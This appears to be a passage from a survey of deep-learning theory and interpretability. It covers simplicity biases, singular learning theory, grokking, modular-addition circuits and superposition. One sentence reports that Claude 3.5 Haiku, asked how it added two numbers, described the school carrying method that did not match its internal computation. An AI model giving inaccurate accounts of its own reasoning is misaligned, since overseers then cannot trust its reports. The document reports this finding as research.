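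In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network that learned about plants and animals first separated the two groups, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for linear networks trained on data with a tree-like structure, where broad distinctions have larger singular values. However, their earlier paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), cautioned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extended the method to some nonlinear networks by using modules built from linear networks to calculate how they learn. These networks use ReLU, a common step that sets negative numbers to zero.

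### Simple statistics before complex ones

Image classifiers show a related order, although no one can solve their training exactly. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) propose that a classifier first uses the average of each class, then how the inputs vary together (their covariance), and only later more complicated patterns. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

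They first derived it for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. Its weights w determine a straight boundary between the classes. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance within the classes, the weights first point in the direction

w ∝ μ₊ − μ₋,

and then turn towards

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The second formula is a standard statistical classifier called Fisher's linear discriminant, which makes fewer errors because it takes the shape of each class into account. But the classes in the example are rectangles, which averages and covariances don't fully describe. Higher-order statistics then turn the boundary further, towards the one that separates the rectangles perfectly.

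To test the idea on larger networks, the researchers made three imitations of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest matched the averages and covariances of each class but otherwise looked like noise. The other two came from image generators and were more realistic. The researchers trained a ResNet18 separately on the real photographs and on each imitation, then tested every version on real photographs.

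| Training images | How long test accuracy matched that of the network trained on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct averages and covariances only | About 50 steps |
| Images from a simpler generator | About 1,000 steps |
| Images from a more accurate generator | About 2,000 steps |

For about the first 50 steps, the details missing from the crudest imitation made no visible difference to accuracy. The same order appeared in other architectures and in a ResNet18 already trained on a different image collection, so the effect doesn't depend on random starting weights. But two networks with the same accuracy may make different mistakes, and Refinetti and colleagues call for finer measures and studies of what happens inside the layers.

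Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained networks on real images and gave them artificial ones at intervals during training. Their reason for expecting simple statistics to matter first comes from expanding the loss around the average input μ. For a single input value x, the expansion is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½L″(μ)E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙L‴(μ)E[(x − μ)³] + …

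The second term on the right depends on the variance of the data and the third on how lopsided the data are. The later terms should be small early in training because they are multiplied by smaller and smaller fractions, so the network has little to gain from the statistics they contain. This is a motivation rather than a proof, because it assumes that the derivatives of the loss are well behaved at the start.

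One test altered the images of one class to match the averages and covariances of another, while changing each image as little as possible. A network that ignored the alteration would name the new class less often than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. After 1,024 training steps, one family of networks named it more than 40% of the time. Another test used noisy images that contained only the simple statistics of their class. On some datasets, certain networks at first classified these images more accurately than real ones.

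By the end of training (65,536 steps), the networks had become much less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on the artificial images often fell below chance. Accuracy declined little on very simple datasets such as handwritten digits, probably because averages and covariances are almost enough to draw a recognisable digit. Belrose and colleagues found that language models also rely on simple word-sequence statistics early in training.

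Averages and covariances therefore explain much of what an image network does after a thousand steps, but they predict the finished network's behavior poorly. The finished network may still depend on the right averages and covariances, together with patterns that the artificial images lack.

### Two meanings of simple

Another well-known result is that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions first. A network trained to fit the curve sin x + sin 10x will usually fit sin x before sin 10x. This bias concerns the function the network computes, whereas the distributional simplicity bias concerns which facts about the data influence it.

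A network can come to depend on more complex statistics of its data without its function becoming more complex. The single neuron in the study by Refinetti and colleagues has a straight boundary throughout training, but the direction of that boundary depends on increasingly complex statistics. A fairly simple statistic can also distinguish classes that no straight boundary separates. Suppose that one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The classes have the same average and can't be separated by a straight line, but their covariances differ.

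*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that training starts with an essentially linear classifier and left open which measure of complexity rises after that. Without such a measure, "networks learn simple things first" is hard to test, because whatever a network learned first can be called simple afterwards. The deep linear theory avoids this problem because researchers can calculate the singular values from the data before training.

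### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, which studies how many different settings of the weights give nearly the same loss. Take a setting w* at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ Cε^λ,

where C is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that much of the neighbourhood works almost equally well, so the network's behaviour depends on fewer independent adjustments of its weights.

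A model with two weights shows what λ measures. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = ½. In a model where every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it is usually lower, because many changes to the weights cancel out. In the deep linear network, for example, doubling c and halving d doesn't change their product, so the output stays the same.

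The coefficient matters because of a result in Bayesian statistics, in which each setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. For n training examples, the free energy of a region of settings around w* is approximately

F = nL(w*) + λ ln n,

and regions with lower free energy are more probable. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30. With few examples, the simpler region is more probable. At about 20,000 examples, 0.01n overtakes 20 ln n and the more complex region becomes more probable. Around that point, nearly all the probability moves from one region to the other, and in this theory "phase transition" has that precise meaning.

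Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for a transformer, so they estimate it. They start from a checkpoint, make many random changes to its weights while favouring changes that keep the loss low, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = (n/ln n) × (average loss of the changed networks − loss of the checkpoint).

The theory requires the network to be at a local minimum, but checkpoints from the middle of training usually are not, so the estimate is less reliable for them than the formula suggests.

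### Developmental interpretability

In 2023, researchers in singular learning theory and AI alignment proposed a programme called developmental interpretability, which Barez and colleagues list as one of six main orientations in the field. Its proponents want to find the phase transitions in a training run, work out what structure forms in each, and use the sequence to understand the finished network. They compare this to how biologists study embryos to understand adult animals.

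In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. Other measurements of the model's behaviour and internal parts also changed from stage to stage. The model first learned common pairs and longer sequences of tokens, and later formed the heads that make up the induction circuit. They also found stages in a transformer that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input.

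The coefficient showed when the network was changing, but the researchers had to inspect the attention heads to see what had formed. Because the coefficient is a single number for the whole network, it could be the same for two quite different circuits.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang and colleagues refined the measurement by varying the weights of one attention head at a time and keeping the rest fixed. They could also calculate the loss on one type of text, such as computer code, to see which data a head had specialised in. In a two-layer model like the earlier one, the measurements for different heads separated over training as the heads took on different roles. These measurements also led the researchers to a circuit that handles common combinations of tokens. This is a better result for the programme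 than the stages alone, because the researchers used evidence from training to find a part of the finished model that earlier analysis had missed.

The main criticism of the programme is that its theory doesn't describe ordinary training. The free energy formula describes how probability shifts between regions as the amount of data grows, whereas gradient descent follows one path through the weights over time. A Bayesian phase transition is a shift in probability between regions, so a single path can't have one.

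Proponents reply that the shape of the loss governs both processes, and they conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen in training are transitions as the theory defines them. Researchers have compared the two processes in detail in a toy model of superposition, but a match there is limited support for a claim about transformers. In the two-layer language model, the coefficient and the internal structures changed at the same time. This evidence is observational, so it leaves open whether the geometry of the loss caused the structures to form.

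Critics also doubt that sudden changes deserve so much attention, since much of a network's learning could be gradual. Proponents accept that not everything arises in sudden transitions and argue only that enough does to make them a useful guide. This would be hard to show without a measure of how much of the finished network the transitions account for, and the programme's founders named such a measure as a priority.

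### From solvable networks to large ones

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the optimistic case for this kind of mathematics. It compares solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to understand more complicated atoms. It argues that solvable networks reveal phenomena to look for in realistic ones. Its leading example is networks' tendency to learn strong components of a task before weak ones. Small starting weights, greater depth and noisier training steps all strengthen this tendency, so the theory also shows what a developer could change to make learning more or less gradual.

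The paper proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that would predict broad statistics of training, and treats tracking individual weights in practical systems as nearly hopeless. Some solvable models are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, including models of attention and modular arithmetic, but each covers only part of what such networks do. The paper says that no unified framework has emerged, so its title forecasts a theory that does not yet exist. Biderman and colleagues judge the field to be far from a scientific theory. The two papers differ more in outlook than in substance, since both call for predictions that experiments can prove wrong, and neither claims that current theory can predict the circuits of a large language model.

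The optimistic paper reproduces an experiment that shows why predicting the loss is not enough. Researchers trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a smaller one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small factor, its weights moved a long way and gathered around the directions used by the smaller network's three neurons. With a large factor, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". An analyst inspecting the weights would find something like the three neurons only after rich training.

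Even the fully solved deep linear network leaves its internal parts partly undetermined. Saxe and colleagues show that, from small starting weights, its two layers have the form

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ,

where U and V contain the property and item patterns, A contains the strengths of the modes, and R is an arbitrary rotation. The rotation cancels when the layers are multiplied, so it has no effect on the output, but it determines which hidden neurons carry which mode. After training from one seed, a single neuron might carry the difference between birds and fish. After training from another, the same difference might be spread over every neuron. The theory gives the strength of that mode at every moment in both runs, but it can't predict what happens when a researcher switches off neuron 7.

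*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies the idea of modes to nonlinear networks. Honarvar recorded how all the weights moved during training and extracted the main patterns of joint movement. In 15 small networks trained to fit a sine curve, ten patterns reproduced the accumulated change in output almost perfectly. In a small transformer that learned an induction task, suppressing the leading patterns during training reduced accuracy on new examples, while suppressing comparable control patterns did not. So at least in that task, the leading patterns helped the network generalize. But the patterns can't be used to forecast a training run, because Honarvar calculates them from the complete run. Each pattern is also spread over thousands of weights, so finding one doesn't yet identify a circuit.

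Theory has described how an actual circuit forms when the network and task were small enough, as in the work of Muşat and colleagues on induction heads. But a large language model has many heads that could do the same job, and several different circuits might lower the loss equally well. A theory based on singular values, data statistics or the local learning coefficient may predict that the model will learn to use repeated text, and perhaps roughly when. Researchers still have to examine the finished model to find out which heads it uses.

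## Modular addition: a toy network fully explained, and how large models add

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because 8 + 7 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Researchers have explained small networks trained on this task more fully than almost any others, and have tracked the mechanism they found through training. Large language models can also add, so this is a good test of whether a complete explanation of a toy model applies to them too.

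### Grokking

Interest in modular addition began with an odd training curve in *Grokking* (2022). Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of a table of equations and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

In their best-known run, the researchers trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those equations right. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking.

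Grokking depends on how much data the network has. Training and test accuracy rise together when the network trains on plenty of equations, but test accuracy lags behind when it has few, and the delay grows quickly as the data shrinks. In one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed about a quarter of the possible equations to generalise, and near that limit each 1% cut in the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. The network never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of the equations.

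### The algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does after it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

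The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. More exactly, for a modulus P and a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, it does the following:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a vector, represents a by cos(2πka/P) and sin(2πka/P), and represents b in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values to get the cosine and sine for a + b. They use the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
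3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), added up over the frequencies. The highest score wins.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. With k = 1, the number 3 lies at about 154° on the circle and 5 at about 257°. Together they make 411°, which is the same direction as 51°, the position of 1. The network gets there by multiplying coordinates: the cosine of the sum is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the sine is about 0.78. Those are the coordinates of 1. The scores are then:

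| Possible answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. Adding the second frequency widens the gap to 2 against 0.40, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. The second frequency matters more when the modulus is larger. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, an answer that was off by 8 scored 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

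### Testing the explanation

To check that the network works this way, the researchers replaced parts of it with the formulas meant to describe them. Simple combinations of sines and cosines at one frequency described 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well. Replacing these neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

They also found that removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. Finally, they blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the MLP should affect the answer. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

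These ablations make the explanation much stronger than most because they show that the network depends on the proposed mechanism and on little else. Four more networks, trained with different seeds, used the same algorithm, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies. Someone who had studied one network could therefore have predicted the algorithm in the next but not its frequencies.

### Looking back through training

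Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished network, they measured two new losses at its checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it measures how well the new algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training equations when those frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network performs without the new algorithm. Nanda and colleagues called these losses progress measures because both change gradually while test accuracy seems stuck.

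The run had three phases by these measures. Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised the training equations and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was building the circular algorithm and relying less on memory. Test loss hardly moved, because the memorised answers still interfered on new equations. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of the remaining memorising mechanism, and test accuracy rose sharply.

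The network had therefore formed the mechanism behind the sudden jump in accuracy before the jump occurred. Using the jump to date the mechanism would place it thousands of epochs too late.

The case also shows how an early checkpoint can mislead. At epoch 1,400 the network answered all the training equations correctly because it had memorised them. Memorisation doesn't explain how the finished network answers those same equations.

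The researchers in this study needed the finished network to interpret the checkpoints, because they calculated their progress measures from its final frequencies. They suggested avoiding this by trying every frequency, but that version still assumes that the network will use a circular algorithm. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. Even a slightly different task may need another measure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tracked progress on modular addition well with a measure of how few frequencies dominate, but needed one that compared sines with cosines for modular multiplication.

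### Why memorising comes first and loses

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that already gets its training data right should change its method at all. Their answer depends on weight decay. Training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. A network with perfect accuracy can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

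Efficiency explains why the network ends up relying on the generalising circuit, but explaining the delay requires a further assumption, that this circuit is slower to learn. The researchers checked their reasoning in a simulation where each circuit's strength was the product of two weights, much like the modes of a deep linear network. When the generalising circuit was efficient but slow to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When they made it as fast to learn as the other circuit, test loss fell straight away, and when they made it inefficient, test loss never fell. But they set the speeds by hand and left open why generalising circuits are slower to learn in real networks.

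The theory's best support comes from its predictions. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency should stay the same. At some critical training set size, the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed the two trends by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the generalising circuit.

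They then predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on all the equations until the networks made no errors, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining equations fell sharply to near zero. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold.

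This result is also a reason to be cautious about using early checkpoints to explain a trained network. The network had the general algorithm at an earlier checkpoint and then lost it without training on any new examples.

The fourth, less definite prediction was that near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations, and at least six clearly ended up in this state. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before reaching perfect accuracy.

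The account's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their most dramatic run, but Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their network without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower. They accept that their explanation is incomplete.

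Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a related account in *Omnigrok*, tracing grokking to the size of the weights. Training loss can be low at many weight sizes, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore memorise the training data long before its weights reach that range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. So grokking is not limited to arithmetic, but producing it on other kinds of data took an unusual set-up.

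### Clocks and pizzas

The explanation by Nanda and colleagues covers their networks well. It turned out to cover fewer of the neighbouring networks than one might expect.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and called the algorithm above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers. Attention makes this easy because the attention weights can depend on one number while the content they multiply depends on the other. When Zhong and colleagues made the attention weights the same for every input, the network used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

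The Pizza takes the average of the two points on the circle, which lies somewhere inside it. The direction of this midpoint from the centre reveals the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The score for an answer c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/P)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

In the earlier example with modulus 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

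Both algorithms can reach perfect accuracy, so you can't tell from test scores which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues adjusted the attention gradually and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Networks with more variable attention tended to use the Clock, while those with wider layers tended to use the Pizza. A seemingly trivial change to a toy model can therefore change its mechanism. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, and many used neither in a clean form. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

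The finished Pizza network also contained three extra circles that contributed little. It scored 99.7% with only the three main circles and 16.7% with only the extra ones. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to help with nearly opposite pairs, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. If so, they are the kind of vestigial structure Naomi Saphra warns about. Removing the same circles at earlier checkpoints would test the conjecture.

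*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) questioned whether the two algorithms are so different. It re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found that the Clock network's internal representations formed almost the same disc as the Pizza network's. The Clock network's representations also varied with the distance between the two numbers, which was thought to be a distinguishing feature of Pizza networks. A network that received the two numbers' vectors separately, instead of added together, formed a torus (a ring-doughnut shape). How the inputs enter the network may therefore matter more than the distinction between Clock and Pizza.

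### Rival explanations and a unified one

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set to get a third. Another is combining two rearrangements of a list by doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve all such tasks with a general version of the circular algorithm that uses matrices in place of rotations.

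*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five or six objects and came to a different conclusion. Almost every neuron sorted the rearrangements into a few classes called cosets. One neuron might in effect check whether the combined rearrangement moves the second object to the fourth place. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers that don't move it there. Enough of these checks together leave only one answer.

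The two teams had found regularities in similar networks but described different algorithms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that the coset explanation is incomplete, because many sets of weights would fit the description and some of them would give wrong answers. It tests explanations by whether they make it possible to prove how accurate a network is without trying every input. Its fuller explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

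McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all carry out one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old method for identifying a number by using each of its remainders to narrow the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

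A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency favours a set of neighbouring answers (neighbouring on that frequency's circle) and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If m frequencies are chosen at random and

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

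then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies will do. That fits the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found.

The unified account held across networks with one to four layers and many settings. It deliberately leaves out how a network computes each part, so nobody could use it to work out what happens to a Clock network when its attention stops varying. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition, and rely on the work of Stander and colleagues for rearrangements. They found that networks need far fewer frequencies once they have a trainable embedding or more than one layer, but couldn't explain why.

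So whether these toy networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description includes. The coarser description is more likely to hold in another network, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of an intervention.

### How language models add

The last digit of a sum wraps round after 9, although the sum itself does not. For example, 36 + 59 ends in 5 because 6 + 9 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. A language model could therefore use modular addition to find the last digit, as long as it had another way to get the size of the answer right.

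Two studies found circular representations of numbers in language models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the older model GPT-2 XL on addition. Its MLPs mainly used slowly varying waves to estimate the size of the answer, while its attention heads mainly used fast ones for facts such as whether the answer was odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters that had no special training in arithmetic. These models represented a number a approximately by

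a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term grows steadily and the others trace circles, so the numbers lie on a helix. On the circle with T = 10, 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5.

This is the clearest case of transfer from the toy model. Replacing a model's own representation of a number with a fitted helix preserved much of its effect on the answer, so the helix was more than a visible pattern. But the toy model did not predict the whole representation. It had no term that grew steadily with the number, because numbers wrap around in modular addition and their size doesn't matter. Its frequencies were also arbitrary and changed with the seed, whereas the language models' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit numbers written in base ten.

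The models may also add the way the toy network does, but this is less certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use a version of the Clock, in which attention heads bring the two helices together and MLPs produce a helix for the sum. However, they could not isolate exactly how the MLPs produce that helix. This step distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza, and Nanda and colleagues had traced it in the toy network.

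Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that Meta's Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They found that a small share of the model's neurons did most of the arithmetic. Each followed a simple rule, such as becoming active when the answer lay between 150 and 180, or when one of the numbers left a certain remainder on division. Each rule raised the scores of a set of answers, and the right answer usually ended up with the highest score. Switching off the neurons for a rule reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to much more than on others.

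The two views are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that follows a remainder rule also varies periodically with the number, and the toy network too adds up many partial scores, none of which settles the answer alone. The views differ on whether the rules form something as systematic as a Clock. The range rules have no counterpart in the toy network, and a collection of rules can fail to cover some sums, which would explain why language models make mistakes that a complete algorithm would not.

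*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the answer was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers traced these paths partly through a more interpretable substitute for the model, so they may have missed steps that the substitute doesn't capture.

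A different toy model would have drawn researchers' attention to different parts of how large models add. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of long numbers and found that it handled the digits in parallel, each with its own calculation. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, later found groups of neurons in language models that deal separately with units, tens and hundreds. By altering one group, they could change one digit of the answer and leave the others alone. Language models have both the circles found in the modular toy and the separate treatment of digits found in the long-addition toy, but researchers could not have predicted from either toy which of its features a language model would share.

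### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

The toy network's training history is a poorer guide to large models than its circular representations of numbers are. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found that simple rules were the main source of its accuracy both early in training and at the end. Studying an early checkpoint from that run would therefore have led to roughly the right kind of explanation for the final model, while doing the same with the modular addition network would have led to the wrong one.

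When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition from random weights, it used only the slowly varying waves and was less accurate than the fine-tuned model. Giving a randomly initialised model the number embeddings from a pretrained one restored the accuracy. The fine-tuned model's way of adding therefore depended on representations formed during pretraining on general text, so studying the fine-tuning alone could not have explained it.

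Grokking may also not occur in pretraining, at least in its original form. It requires training on a limited set of examples many times, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new sums at every step, training and test loss fell together. Grokking appeared only when they limited the training set to 700 sums. Varma and colleagues add that their explanation of grokking needs two clearly separated kinds of circuit, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. A language model has many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, so its progress could be much smoother.

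*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) nevertheless reports grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The model's loss on different parts of the training data became low and stable at different times, and its performance on related test questions kept improving afterwards. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and during this period the routes of different training examples became more alike. The paper interprets this as a move from memorising to generalising.

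That is evidence of delayed generalisation in a real pretraining run, but in a looser sense than Power and colleagues meant. Their network memorised some entries of a table and was tested on the rest. Test questions in mathematics or programming are not related to the training data in that way, and the model may have improved on them because it was still learning from other text. Finding that routes became more similar also does not identify a circuit. To show that pretraining repeats what happened in the modular network, researchers would have to find both a memorising mechanism and a general mechanism for the same task, and observe the general one take over.

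## Superposition: a toy model used to interpret large ones

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the text, so a researcher who sees one become active can't tell which property it is responding to. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network that does this and is simple enough to explain. Its task is simpler than that of the modular addition networks, since it only stores numbers and reproduces them. But it has widely influenced the study of large models because it suggested a way to look for features in any network.

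### Storing features in too few dimensions

The input is a list x of n numbers. Each number stands for a feature, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a photograph. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

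Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Because the researchers invented the features, they know what the network ought to represent. Nobody knows that for a language model.

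Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions, and keeps only the most important ones. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

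### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why superposition is worthwhile when features are rare. Suppose two equally important features have to share one dimension, there are no biases, and each feature is active with probability p.

The network can store the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly and gives zero for the other. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the expected squared error, summed over both outputs, is p² × 2 × 1/6, or p²/3. The network can instead keep one feature and drop the other, with W = [1, 0]. It then always gives zero for the dropped feature. The square of a random value between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the expected squared error is p/3.

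Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly in a comment published with the paper and found another solution. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 1/√2, and each output is the average of the two inputs. The loss is then p/3 − p²/4.

| How the network stores the features | Expected cost | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | p²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.213 |
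| One kept, one dropped | p/3 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| Both in the same direction | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.107 |

Opposite directions are the cheapest of these options until p reaches 4/7.

Whether superposition is better also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature has importance I, below 1, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6 with opposite directions and Ip/3 with that feature dropped. Superposition therefore has the lower loss when p is less than 2I/(1 + I). For a feature a tenth as important as the other, this means each must be active less than about 18% of the time.

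Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and the results changed abruptly at boundaries of this kind. They call this a phase change because the best arrangement switches where the loss curves of two arrangements cross. The change appears between networks trained on different data, and a single network need not go through it during training.

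### Pentagons and other shapes

In a larger experiment, the researchers used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

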